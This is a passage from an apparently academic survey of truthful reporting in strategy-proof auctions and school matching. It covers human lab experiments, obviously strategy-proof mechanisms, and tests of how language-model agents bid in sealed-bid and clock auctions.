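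The mug required a different test, because nobody had told the participants what it was worth to them. Suppose a woman bid $10 and her opponent bid $7. If $10 is her true value, winning the mug for $7 is worth $3 to her. Without revealing who had won, Rosato and Tymula offered her a series of choices between buying the mug for $7 and receiving various sums. If she preferred buying the mug to receiving $4, it was worth at least $11 to her, so she had underbid. If she preferred receiving $2 to buying the mug, it was worth at most $9 to her, so she had overbid.

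Nine participants made inconsistent choices. Of the other 69, only 9 had bid within 25 cents of the value their choices implied. But this test probably makes people look less truthful than they were. Someone who isn't sure what a mug is worth to her may give slightly different answers a few minutes apart without misreporting anything. Rosato and Tymula also acknowledge that the bids could be accurate and the later choices distorted. The voucher results don't have this problem.

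People who overbid for the voucher were as likely to underbid as to overbid for the mug, and the sizes of the two deviations were unrelated. Overbidding therefore does not seem to be a fixed trait that a seller could measure once and correct for, though a single bid per auction is a noisy measure of a person's habits.

Another experiment, *Entry into Auctions*, found that bidders in second-price auctions bid above their value more than half the time, and these bids exceeded the value by 27% on average. Overbidding is still common, but we can no longer assume that most untruthful bids will be too high.

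### Applicants who ask for too little

In real matching systems, researchers usually can't tell whether a ranking is truthful, because they don't know what applicants want. The Israeli system that assigns psychology students to graduate programmes is a partial exception. Some programmes offer places both with and without a scholarship, and applicants rank these separately. It is hard to see why anybody would prefer the same place without the money, yet some applicants ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out.

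Avinatan Hassidim and colleagues studied a graduate admissions system in which truth-telling is a dominant strategy for applicants. Barthe and colleagues report that Hassidim's team found that nearly 20% of applicants obviously misrepresented their preferences. The true share may be higher, because it is not obvious when an applicant hides a preference for one university over another. The applicants were choosing a graduate education, so it is hard to attribute the result to low stakes, as one might in a laboratory auction. In 2018, Alex Rees-Jones presented evidence that some American medical students also try to game the residency match, where doing so is futile.

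The Israeli applicants asked for less than they wanted. They may have thought that requesting a scholarship would reduce their chances of admission, which is true of many ordinary applications but not of this procedure. An auction bidder who thinks a high bid improves her chances at no cost makes the opposite mistake, but she too is applying a rule that works elsewhere.

The problem was different in Denver and New Orleans, where few of the parents trusted the advice to rank schools in their true order of preference. A better explanation of the form would not have helped a parent who thought the officials were wrong or hiding something. The study didn't count false rankings, so it can't show how often distrust led to one.

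### Explanations and their predictions

Many explanations for high bids in first-price auctions do not apply to second-price auctions. For example, a risk-averse bidder in a first-price auction has a reason to bid more, because a higher bid makes winning more likely. In a second-price auction, bidding her true value is a dominant strategy whatever her attitude to risk. *An Externality-Robust Auction* makes this point about most behavioural models of overbidding, and adds that spite is one of the few motives that can still lead people to overbid in a second-price auction. The table lists the main candidate explanations.

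| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Bidders do not reason case by case | Mistakes persist unless feedback makes them visible |
| Bidders underestimate their losses | Overbidding, which falls when losses become more serious |
| Bidders enjoy winning | Overbidding in every auction format |
| Bidders are spiteful | Overbidding mainly by those who expect to lose |
| Bidders are averse to losses | Different behaviour with objects than with money |
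| Participants distrust the advice | Lies by people who have been told that truth is best |
| Mistakes cost little | Small errors in both directions, rarer when they cost more |

Georganas, Levin and McGee (2017), in *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions*, designed an experiment that separates several of these. They recruited 150 students at Ohio State University for sessions of 60 auctions, with three or six bidders and values between 0 and 100. At different times in each session, the experimenters multiplied winners' losses by 1, 0.1 or 20. A truthful bidder never loses money, so the multiplier does not affect the dominant strategy, and someone who understood that strategy would not have changed her bids in response.

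The students changed their bids when the size of their potential losses changed. In three-bidder sessions that began with normal losses, bids averaged 2.8 above value. The average rose to 7.5 when the experimenters cut losses to a tenth, and fell to 1.1 when they multiplied losses by 20. It moved as soon as the multiplier changed, before anybody had suffered a loss under the new one, so the bidders were not reacting to such a loss. The same broad pattern appeared when the multipliers came in a different order, although in one set of sessions bids were only slightly higher with reduced losses than with normal ones. In the sessions that started with losses multiplied by 20, ten bidders went bankrupt and had to leave, which removed some of the boldest bidders from the later averages.

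This suggests that most bidders were weighing gains against losses but miscalculating. Levin and colleagues proposed in 1987 that overbidders are under "the illusion that it improves the probability of winning with no real cost". Georganas and colleagues turned this idea into a model. Suppose a bidder slightly overestimates how close her rivals' values are to her own and expects to pay 5% less than she would when she wins above her value. With three bidders, the model predicts that she will bid about 5% above her value when losses are normal, 10% when they are cut to a tenth, and 0.5% when they are multiplied by 20.

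If bidders overbid because they enjoy winning, their bids should change in the same direction, but by much more. Suppose winning is worth 3 to a bidder in addition to the item. She should accept a loss of up to 3, so she should bid 3 above her value. When a loss counts for only a tenth as much, she should bid 30 above her value, and when it counts 20 times as much, only 0.15 above. The averages moved far less, though the gap could be smaller if some bidders enjoy winning more than others.

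Georganas and colleagues admit that a model in which bidders enjoy winning and make random errors fits their data slightly better overall than their own model. They object mainly that people should also enjoy winning an ascending auction, where they hardly overbid. Some of the best evidence that people enjoy winning comes from *Entry into Auctions*, whose participants were too willing to enter given how others actually bid, although people who overestimate their profits would also enter too often.

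A small underbid costs about as much as an equally small overbid, so if people made mistakes only because mistakes cost little, they would bid too low about as often as too high. Georganas and colleagues tested models in which errors become rarer as they become more expensive, and found that the models predicted far more underbidding than actually occurred. The low cost of mistakes helps to explain why they persist, but not why the early experiments found so many more overbids than underbids.

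In *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch suggest that the imbalance arises because people quickly understand that bidding below their value can't help them, but don't see that the same is true of bidding above it. To see this, a bidder has to ask when a higher bid would change the result, which Kagel and Levin thought people do not naturally do. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that bidders don't look for a dominant strategy and have to discover it through feedback.

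Spite seems to matter mainly when bidders know something about their rivals. In the Houston auctions, bidders knew only the range of possible values. Students with low values overbid by no more than students with high values, although they had the best chance of safely raising someone else's price. Georganas and colleagues counted 867 bids between 95 and 100, and only 12 came from bidders with values in the bottom quarter.

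In *Understanding overbidding in second price auctions*, Cooper and Fang (2008) gave or sold bidders rough information about an opponent's value. Small and medium overbids were more common when bidders thought the opponent's value was similar to their own, which fits a version of the enjoyment-of-winning hypothesis. Large overbids were more common when bidders thought the opponent's value was much higher, which fits spite. *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* notes that a strategy that is dominant in terms of money may not be dominant for someone who cares what others earn. A spiteful overbidder may therefore understand the auction fully.

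A bidder who wants to make money and knows that bidding truthfully is the dominant strategy has no use for information about an opponent. Georganas and colleagues report that bidders in Cooper and Fang's experiment who paid for this information were significantly more likely to overbid, while those who did not pay behaved much as the theory predicts. Buying the information was therefore a sign that a bidder had not found the dominant strategy.

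There is less direct evidence for loss aversion. A loss-averse person minds losing something more than she enjoys gaining the same thing. In one version of the theory, she compares what she gets with what she expected, and counts mugs and money separately. The theorem then uses the wrong payoff for her, so truthful bidding may no longer be her best strategy. The theory could explain why voucher bids and mug bids were not linked in Sydney, but so could chance errors, and Rosato and Tymula leave the question open.

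### Lies that change nothing

One might object that many of these misreports do no harm, because most false bids leave the result of the auction unchanged.

A rough estimate from the Houston figures assumes that one bidder always bids $1.08 above her value and her four rivals bid truthfully. Averaged over all her possible values, overbidding costs her 1.08²/(2 × 28.30), or about 2 cents per auction. A truthful bidder would earn about 94 cents per auction on average, because she wins one time in five and gains $4.72 when she does. The overbidder therefore loses only about 2% of her earnings and could easily never notice.

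However, the cost grows with the square of the deviation, so a student who always added $5 would lose about 44 cents per auction, nearly half her earnings. A lie that costs the liar almost nothing can also be expensive for others. If all five bidders add $1.08, the bidder with the highest value still wins, but she pays the seller $1.08 more and her gain falls from $4.72 to $3.64. Each bidder then loses an average of about 22 cents per auction, roughly ten times what her own mistake costs her.

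Rare losses can also be large. Georganas and colleagues multiplied losses by 20 in three-bidder sessions that had begun with normal losses. Winners then lost money in only 0.6% of auctions, but those losses averaged 207 units, more than the 150 each bidder had started with.

False rankings can be harmless for a similar reason, but leaving out an ambitious choice is safe only when the applicant is right about her chances. In the earlier example with three schools, Ana ranked North first, but North preferred Ben and she ended up at South. If she had expected this and left North off her list, she would still have gone to South. But if Ben had moved to another city before the match, she would have missed a place at North because she hadn't listed it.

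The Israeli figure counts false rankings, so the number of applicants who lost a scholarship by submitting one must be smaller. Even a false ranking that doesn't change anyone's placement can mislead an authority that uses the lists to decide which schools to expand.

### Where the argument for truthful bids breaks down

In the experiments with money values that Rosato and Tymula compare, between 21% and 44% of bids were truthful. For the rest, at least one of the premises about the bidder must have failed, and the evidence is clearest for the premise that bidders believe truth is best. In Masuda and colleagues' Osaka experiment, advising bidders in writing that truth was best removed a third of the untruthful bids. Some of that was obedience, but students who went on lying may not have believed the advice, so ignorance and disbelief could account for considerably more than a third of the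 untruthful bids. In auctions, mistaken beliefs led mostly to overbidding in the early experiments and to both overbidding and underbidding in later ones. In the Israeli match, the visible errors were requests for too little.

The assumption that people want the highest payoff has more support. Bidders who cut their bids as soon as losses become more serious evidently care about money. Spite and enjoyment of winning are exceptions that push bids up, but none of these experiments establishes what share of bidders they affect.

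Indifference between truth and a lie probably matters little in laboratory auctions where bidders don't know each other's values, because almost any lie could reduce their earnings. It matters more when bidders know everyone's values, as in one part of Andreoni, Che and Kim's experiment, because a likely loser can raise the price at little risk. An applicant who is sure that a school will reject her is in a similar position, but she is more likely to leave the school off her list than to exaggerate.

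Slips, such as mistyped bids, are the hardest failure to identify because they look like any other bid. Kagel and Levin counted bids within five cents of the value as truthful because people like round numbers. In Sydney, three voucher bids differed from the value by more than $11, one too high and two too low. Even if all three were slips, they would explain only 3 of the 47 untruthful bids.

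## Stronger guarantees and clearer explanations

If many people bid untruthfully because they cannot see that bidding truthfully is best, a designer can look for rules that make this easier to see. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) defined a property meant to identify such rules. It is stronger than strategy-proofness, and a program can check whether a rule has it.

Li began with the fact that bidders follow their dominant strategy far more often in an ascending clock auction than in a second-price sealed-bid auction, which standard theory could not explain. In a clock auction, the price rises and bidders choose only whether to stay or leave, until one remains and pays the price at which the last rival left. If every bidder settles on a leaving price in advance, the winner and the price are the same as in a second-price auction with those leaving prices as sealed bids. Staying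 until the price reaches one's value is therefore a dominant strategy in the clock auction, just as bidding one's value is in the second-price auction.

### The worst of truth against the best of a lie

Strategy-proofness compares a truthful bid with a lie against the same rival bids, one case at a time. Li's comparison is cruder. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at every point where an alternative first departs from it, the following holds:

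worst payoff(keep to the strategy) ≥ best payoff(depart from it)

The worst and best outcomes are those that could result from anything the other participants might do. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if truth-telling is an obviously dominant strategy for every participant.

Our bidder values the item at 60. In the sealed auction she makes a single decision, so every other bid departs from the truthful one at that point. The worst result of bidding 60 is a payoff of 0, because she may lose. The best result of bidding 80 is a payoff of 60, because everyone else may bid 0 and she would get the item for free. Since 0 is less than 60, bidding truthfully is not obviously dominant. The comparison is unfair, because a bid of 60 would also have won for free against those rivals. But to notice this, she has to compare the two bids case by case, which economists call contingent reasoning.

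With the clock, she can go wrong only by leaving too early or too late. Suppose the price is 40. Leaving now gives her 0. Staying until 60 never gives her less than 0, because either her rivals leave first and she pays at most 60, or she leaves at 60 with nothing. Once the price reaches 60, leaving gives her 0, and staying longer can give her only 0 or a loss. The truthful plan therefore passes the test at both points, and she doesn't have to think about what her rivals will do.

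### Checking the game tree

The two auctions produce the same results from the same values, so the property must also depend on the game tree, which shows who decides when, what they know and what they can choose. A verifier therefore needs this tree as well as the payoff formula. The two-run proofs of dominant strategies held the rivals' bids fixed. For the stronger property, the rivals may behave differently in the two runs, as long as both runs reach the decision where our bidder first chooses differently.

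Finding such a mechanism looks much harder than checking one, because the number of possible trees for a given outcome rule grows exponentially. *On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Golowich and Li, 2021) gives an algorithm that avoids searching them all by building a mechanism from safe yes/no questions. A question is safe if no result of a false answer is better than any result of a true one. "Is your value above 50?" would be an unsafe opening question in our auction, because a bidder with a value of 60 might win for 20 after a false "no" and win nothing after a true "yes". The clock is safe because it starts with the lowest prices, and anyone who answers "no" is out.

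If the algorithm runs out of safe questions before the answers settle the outcome, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism exists. Given a table of everybody's payoffs for every combination of reports, the algorithm finishes in less than quadratic time, while checking ordinary strategy-proofness takes time proportional to the table's size. Logic circuits can describe many rules far more compactly than tables, but both problems then become co-NP-complete. This means a fast general method probably does not exist, though every "no" answer has a short proof.

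The resulting theorem still does not describe how anyone decides. Li does connect obvious dominance to a bidder who knows what each of her actions could lead to but cannot reason case by case. To her, a second-price auction looks the same as a third-price auction, because in both she either wins at a price no higher than her bid or pays nothing. In a third-price auction, bidding above value can be sensible. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when it is dominant in every mechanism that looks the same to such a bidder. The bidder can therefore recognise an obviously dominant strategy, but it is still open whether she looks for one and whether she wants what the payoff formula measures.

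Li illustrates the gap with a multiple-choice mathematics quiz. Every question has one right answer, so answering correctly is obviously dominant, however hard the mathematics is. The definition does not account for how the choices are worded or for the work of finding the right strategy in a long game.

Obvious strategy-proofness offers some protection against a dishonest seller. Li shows that a rule is obviously strategy-proof exactly when a seller can run it while promising each bidder only what that bidder can observe. In a clock auction, a seller can still make our bidder pay 59 by inventing a rival who stays until then. But staying until 60, her value, remains her best plan, whereas in a sealed auction the same trick gives her a reason to bid less than her value.

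### Rules that have no obvious version

Li proves that every obviously strategy-proof mechanism for selling a single item is essentially a clock auction, though each bidder may face a different price. Other problems may have no such mechanism.

Suppose Dora, Emil and Finn each own a house and like their own least. A strategy-proof procedure called top trading cycles lets each person point to their favourite house, carries out any swaps that form a closed loop, and repeats with whoever is left. Dora prefers Emil's house to Finn's. If she answers first and truthfully names Emil's house, Emil and Finn may want each other's houses, and she keeps her own. If she lies and names Finn's house, Finn may want hers, and she gets her second choice. Her worst result from telling the truth is therefore worse than her best result from lying. The same is true for Emil and Finn, so whoever answers first faces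 this problem, regardless of how the questions are ordered.

Deferred acceptance has the same problem. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved that for some school priorities, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism produces the same results as deferred acceptance. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), who tried simpler formats on language models in *Engineering Simplicity*, describe an exception for acyclic priorities, such as when every school ranks the same two applicants above the same other two, even if schools order each pair differently.

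Under the mechanism for such cases, an applicant who has top priority at some remaining school is asked whether that school is her favourite of those left. If she says yes, she gets it at once. Take the earlier example in which Ana prefers North and Ben prefers South, while North prefers Ben and South prefers Ana. Ana is asked whether South is her favourite. If she truthfully says no, she can still fall back on South, so she gains nothing by lying to get it now. When schools rank applicants by their own separate criteria, the rankings need not fit this pattern. Zhu and colleagues knew of no earlier experiment that had tried such a version of deferred acceptance on people.

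Where obviously strategy-proof mechanisms exist, they may give worse results. Ferraioli and Ventre (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*, recall their earlier finding that these mechanisms cannot guarantee results close to the best possible when assigning jobs to machines or choosing a site for a facility. They show that a designer can overcome this limit by catching and fining liars. The expected fine has to cover the gap between the best result of a lie and the worst result of the truth. If that gap is 30, a fine of 30 is enough when the designer catches every liar, but catching one in ten requires a fine of 300. Sales of several items allow a better guarantee even without fines. According to Li, if the items are substitutes and bidders' values are independent, there is always an obviously strategy-proof mechanism that achieves at least half of the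 highest expected total value.

### Sealed bids against a clock

Li tested his theory on 144 students at Ohio State University, in fixed groups of four. Some groups played ten sealed second-price auctions and others ten clock auctions. Values ranged from $10 to $130, and those within a group differed by at most $20. Each group then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant of the same format, with a random surcharge of up to $3. The highest bidder won only if her bid exceeded the second-highest bid by more than the surcharge, and she then paid the second-highest bid plus the surcharge.

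In the final task, the four players divided four money prizes whose amounts they could all see. In one version, each player submitted a ranked list of the prizes, and a computer went through the players in order of a random priority score, giving each the highest-ranked prize still available. In the other version, the players took turns picking. Ranking is strategy-proof but not obviously strategy-proof, because a player might get the second-best prize with a false list in some cases and only the third-best with a true list in others.

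The table gives the average distance between the actual price and the price that truthful bids would have produced. For the prizes, it gives the share of games that ended differently than they would have under truthful play.

| Task | Sealed bids or lists | Clock or turns |
|---|---|---|
| Auction, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Auction, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Surcharge auction, rounds 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
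| Surcharge auction, rounds 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Prizes, ten rounds | 36% | 7% |
| Prizes, one round with higher stakes | 40% | 8% |

If everyone bid truthfully, the winner of the ordinary auction could expect to gain about $4. The early pricing errors under sealed bids were twice as large. The prize results are more striking because nobody had to work out values. In the ten-round version, 29% of the lists put sums of money in the wrong order, most often by swapping the top two. Spite is an unlikely reason, since the prizes always added up to the same total. The one-round version had 404 new participants and prizes of up to $15, and those who submitted a wrong list lost $2.30 on average.

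### How much of the gain is due to obviousness

In a clock auction, bidders decide live, watch the price climb, and usually see how many rivals remain. Only live bidding makes truthful bidding obviously dominant. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated the effects of these three features in an experiment with 340 students in Berlin, using Li's random values and a translation of his instructions.

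Their most useful invention was a sealed auction with a replay. Bidders submitted sealed bids, then watched a clock rise while the computer removed each bidder at her bid. They could not act during the replay, so the auction was strategically still a sealed one. Another version used a live clock that hid how many bidders remained. For the rounds after the first three, the table breaks down the total reduction in the average distance between bids and values from the plain sealed auction to the full clock auction.

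| Step | Truth obviously dominant? | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Add a replay on a clock to sealed bids | No, before and after | About 50% |
| Let bidders decide live | Becomes so at this step | 12%, not statistically significant |
| Show how many bidders remain | Yes, before and after | Almost 40% |

Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement therefore came from changes that a check for obvious strategy-proofness would not detect. A certificate for the sealed auction would be valid with or without the replay, yet people bid quite differently in the two cases. In the plain sealed auction, about 40% of bids eventually exceeded the bidder's value by more than a euro, compared with less than 20% in every other format. The replay seems to discourage overbidding by making people think about their bid one step at a time, starting from low prices.

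Nobody has a good explanation for the effect of showing how many bidders remain. With private values, a bidder learns nothing she needs from a rival's departure. In an analysis they had not planned, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch found that bidders in the full clock auction did better if, in the previous round, a rival had left at a price close to the bidder's own value.

Obviousness did better in the first round, when bids were on average 12 to 15 euros away from values in the sealed formats and 6 to 10 euros away with live clocks. Sealed bidders who had watched one replay then caught up almost at once, so a live clock helped about as much as one or two rounds of experience. The live clock gave no advantage in the surcharge auctions, even at the start, although by then everybody had played ten ordinary rounds.

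For bidders who return every week, then, most of the benefit may come from the replay, which an online seller can add without requiring everyone to be online at once. The first round matters more for people who take part only once, like most school applicants. Li's one-round prize game is the best evidence for them, and feedback can't explain its result because there was none. However, picking from the available prizes is easier than ranking them in several ways, so the result favours taking turns but doesn't establish that obviousness is the reason.

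### Telling people that truth is best

Advice does not change the game tree and can accompany any strategy-proof mechanism. In the Osaka experiment, it raised the share of truthful bids by 26.3 percentage points in the Vickrey auction, but by only 2.5 points, from 5.8% to 8.3%, in the auction where winners paid their own bids and the advice was false. Masuda and colleagues attribute the 23.8-point difference to a better understanding of the auction.

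The estimate of a 23.8-point effect on understanding assumes that people were equally inclined to obey in both auctions. But a truthful winner gains nothing when she pays her own bid, so obeying cost much more in that auction than in the Vickrey auction, and some people who would have obeyed in the Vickrey auction may have refused. The true effect could therefore be smaller.

Before bidding, all the students answered 17 questions about the auction's rules. Without advice, those with a perfect score bid truthfully 21.1% of the time and the others 19.8%, so knowing the rules hardly helped them to see how to bid. With advice, the figures were 52.3% and 36.1%, although a statistical analysis that allowed for differences between individuals did not confirm that perfect scorers responded more strongly to the advice.

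The advice halved the share of underbids, from 16.0% to 7.8%, but cut the share of overbids by less than a third, from 63.4% to 45.3%. This fits Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch's finding that people have more trouble seeing that overbidding is useless than that underbidding is. Practice did not make up for disbelief, as bidders with advice were truthful 46.7% of the time in the first 13 rounds and 47.2% in the last 12. The allocation of items was still close to optimal, achieving 96.7% of the highest possible total value without advice and 97.7% with it.

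Participants also have reason to be wary of such advice. Li remarks that people who do not understand a mechanism well may be justifiably sceptical when its operator calls it strategy-proof. Google once wrongly made this claim about a mechanism it ran.

### Describing the rules differently

Explaining a mechanism in more detail can make participants less truthful. Masuda and colleagues cite a matching experiment by Pablo Guillen and Rustamdjan Hakimov in which telling participants that the mechanism was strategy-proof made them more truthful, but giving them a detailed account of how it worked made them less so.

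Yannai Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz and Clayton Thomas looked for ways to describe the rules that make the incentive to tell the truth visible. In their description of a second-price auction, the other participants' bids set a price for you, and if you bid more than that price, you get the item and pay that price. The outcome is the same as under the usual description, but this one lets you see that your bid doesn't affect your price.

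They call this a menu description, because the others' reports determine a menu and the participant's own report only picks from it. Deferred acceptance can be described this way too. In the earlier example with three schools, Ben's and Cal's rankings and the schools' priorities leave Ana a menu of South and East. North is not on it, because Ben wants to go there and has higher priority than Ana. The procedure gives Ana the school she ranks highest on her menu, which is South. She cannot add North to the menu by changing her list, and a false list can only get her East instead of South.

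In a later laboratory experiment on deferred acceptance, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues found that many people could learn to calculate the mechanism's outcomes without grasping that it was strategy-proof. A menu description conveyed strategy-proofness better, but on average it changed participants' rankings only slightly. Those who understood the property well ranked truthfully at very high rates. Researchers could use a proof assistant to establish that two descriptions always lead to the same outcome, but they would need an experiment to find out which one people understand.

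### Testing incentives on people

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson make such experiments the standard. A mechanism is behaviourally incentive compatible if real participants tell the truth when they face its incentives. Some tests examine behaviour inside the mechanism, for instance by comparing bids with values the experimenter has set, or by checking whether people become more truthful when they learn more about the incentives. Others remove the mechanism and offer people only the incentives.

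Our bidder can illustrate the second kind of test. Her value is 60, and her rival's bid is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. Instead of asking her for a bid, an experimenter could offer her three gambles:

| Gamble | Matching bid | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of between 20 and 60, otherwise nothing | 40 | 16 |
| 60% chance of between 0 and 60, otherwise nothing | 60 | 18 |
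| 80% chance of between −20 and 60, otherwise nothing | 80 | 16 |

Anybody who prefers more money to less should choose the middle gamble, whatever their attitude to risk. It has the same chance of each gain as the third gamble but no chance of a loss. Compared with the first gamble, it adds a chance of winning between 0 and 20. If people choose the middle gamble here but bid 80 in the auction, the auction's format or description obscures its incentives, and a clearer format or description might help. If they choose the third gamble even here, a better description of the auction is unlikely to be enough.

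Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson study belief elicitation, in which experimenters pay people according to how well their stated probabilities match what happens. The most popular payment schemes are incentive compatible in theory but fail these tests. People who were told about the incentives reported their beliefs less truthfully than people who were not.

An experiment of this kind covers all the premises that a proof leaves open, because participants bring their own motives, doubts and slips, and nobody has to model them. But the designer loses the four "everys" of strategy-proofness, since the result holds only for the people, stakes and instructions in the experiment. If 300 people each make one bid and all 300 are truthful, the true rate of lying in their population could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. The experimenter also has to know the participants' values, which is easy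 with money vouchers but hard with schools.

The standard has no natural pass mark either. The inequality in a proof holds or fails, but the 46.9% of bids that were truthful in Osaka could count as a success compared with 20.6% or a failure compared with 100%. A mechanism can also pass because its participants do not understand it. If people report their beliefs honestly only until someone explains how the payments work, an experimenter may be content with the data, but a participant who works out the incentives may stop being honest. In a strategy-proof auction, by contrast, the better a bidder understands the rules, the more reason she has to bid her value.

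## How language-model agents bid and rank

A large language model can read the rules of an auction and reply with a bid. An LLM agent is a program that uses such a model to choose bids, rankings or messages on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. The regret-minimizing agents above adjust their bids over thousands of rounds, but an LLM agent usually has only a description of the auction, like a first-time bidder. However, developers train these models on more text than most first-time bidders have read, and that text almost certainly includes explanations of why truthful bidding is best in a second-price auction.

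Researchers test LLM agents much as they test people. They draw a private value, put it in the prompt along with the rules, and compare the model's bid with that value. Experimenters assume, however, that a student in a laboratory wants the money paid for winning, whereas a model is paid nothing and has only an instruction to earn as much as possible.

### Older models underbid, newer ones rarely do

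In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, results last revised September 2026), Shah, Zhu and colleagues tested five models in seven kinds of auction. Three copies of the same model bid against each other, with no feedback from earlier auctions. The table covers the auctions with independent private values, which ranged from 0 to 49. It shows the average distance between the actual bids and those theory recommends, as a percentage of the average recommended bid, with the number of bids in brackets.

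| Bidder | Second-price | First-price | Usual error in second-price auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6% | 24.8% | Too high |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% (270) | 27.6% (285) | Too low |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% (90) | 24.1% (90) | Too high |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% (87) | 27.1% (90) | Too low |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.9% (90) | 38.2% (90) | Too low |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% (87) | 0.1% (87) | Almost none |

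The figures for people are rough because Shah and colleagues did not have the individual bids from the old experiments, so they simulated bids that fit the published averages. They therefore use the figures only to show which way people err and which auctions people find harder.

Most of the models that made errors bid too little in second-price auctions, where the students in Houston had mostly bid too much. About 31% of GPT-4o's bids were within 2% of its value, and 81% of the rest were too low. All of Gemini 2.0 Flash's untruthful bids were too low. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the exception, with about two-thirds of its untruthful bids above its value.

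Like people, the three larger models without extended reasoning made bigger errors in first-price than in second-price auctions. Their errors were smallest with an ascending clock, where there were enough bids to tell. The order was reversed for Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model.

GPT-5-mini, an August 2025 model that uses extra computation to reason before it answers, bid almost exactly what theory recommends under both rules. Zhu and colleagues found the same contrast between generations. Their main experiment used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, because these models understood the task but still made mistakes. In sealed second-price auctions, all four bid below value on average, by $0.50 to $5.30, again with values up to $49.

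They then tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Given an ordinary description of the rules, these models bid an average of 3 cents away from their values, compared with $3.20 for the older four. The older models' underbidding is therefore a poor guide to how a newer agent will bid in an auction it recognises.

Models from the same family can bid differently. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 second-price auctions with each of two Llama models, in which three copies of the model bid for one item. The winning bid equalled the winner's value in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout, but in only one of 30 with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In every auction, the item went to the bidder who valued it most.

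This gap is smaller than it looks. The winner valued the item at 90 and the runner-up at 65. Llama 3.1 8B's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100 and averaged between 89 and 90. As long as the runner-up bid about 65, each of these bids produced the same winner and price as a truthful bid would have. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, so its perfect score is closer to one decision repeated 30 times than to 30 separate successes.

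The score also depends on extracting the bids correctly from the replies. In a first run, Llama 4 Scout seemed less truthful because the program recorded the first number in each reply as the bid, but the model had mentioned other numbers before its bid. Albayaydh and Zhao corrected this and repeated the run. They used a single provider and two older models, so their result is best read as an example of how much models can differ.

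### Keeping a margin that the auction already provides

Zhu and colleagues asked each model to write a short plan before it bid, and collected 21,990 plans. In sealed second-price auctions, the older models most often planned to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin. GPT-4o, for example, had a value of $34 in one auction, planned to bid just below it, and bid $33.90.

Bidding below her value makes sense for a bidder in a first-price auction, because she gains nothing if she wins and pays her full value. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest rival bid, so bidding below her value doesn't lower the price she pays and can only lose her auctions she would have liked to win.

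The older models rarely misnamed the auction. With the standard description, Claude 3.5 Haiku called it a first-price auction in 19% of its plans, and the other three never did. About half of Claude's plans, 46% of Gemma's and 39% of GPT-4o's mentioned the second price or the second-highest bid. So a plan could mention the right rule and still use reasoning that applies to a different one.

GPT-4o's bids under three payment rules show this most clearly. The table gives bids as a fraction of value, for auctions with three bidders.

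| Rule | Equilibrium bid | GPT-4o's average bid | Plans to bid below value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0.67 | 0.82 | 66% |
| Second-price | 1.00 | 0.88 | 68% |
| Third-price | 2.00 | 0.88 | 60% |

GPT-4o barely changed its bidding when the rule for what the winner pays changed, whereas the Houston students had moved their bids in the right direction.

Gemma's errors had another source. Its plans usually expressed worry about paying too much, and three-quarters of them contained no bidding rule tied to its value. Bids that followed such plans averaged $6.05 too low. Gemini 2.0 Flash also produced a few such plans. In one auction, it had a value of $17, decided that half its value was a good starting point, and bid $8.50.

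The cost of these errors depends on their size, as it does for people. Suppose a bidder with a value of $34 faces two truthful rivals whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $49. If she bids $33.90, she loses about a hundredth of a cent on average. If she bids $5.30 below her value, as Gemma did on average, she loses about 36 cents of the $5.46 that a truthful bid would earn her, or 6.5%. Bidding half her value would lose her half of those earnings. Gemini's bid of $8.50 is therefore expensive, but almost no principal would notice the effect of GPT-4o's ten-cent reasoning mistake in the results.

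### Clocks and added explanations

Because the older models made errors, Zhu and colleagues could use them to test whether a different format or description improves bids. The first change was an ascending clock that did not show when rivals left. The table gives the average bid deviation in dollars.

| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
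| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four averages moved towards zero, Gemma's the most. None of the models stayed in the auction much beyond its value. In a clock auction a bidder never names a bid, so she has no figure to subtract a margin from.

Unlike sealed-bid auctions, clock auctions also require an agent to follow a price-by-price procedure. GPT-5-mini, the most accurate sealed bidder in Shah and colleagues' tests, stated the dominant strategy at once but did not complete this procedure in any run, so it left no usable bids in their clock auctions. A principal whose agent did that in a real auction would lose an item it could have won.

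A simpler change is to keep the sealed bid and describe it as the price at which the bidder would leave an imaginary clock auction. Shah and colleagues found that this helped GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not Gemini 2.0 Flash. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, it helped Gemma a great deal and made Gemini's bidding much worse, so the average effect across the four models was not statistically significant.

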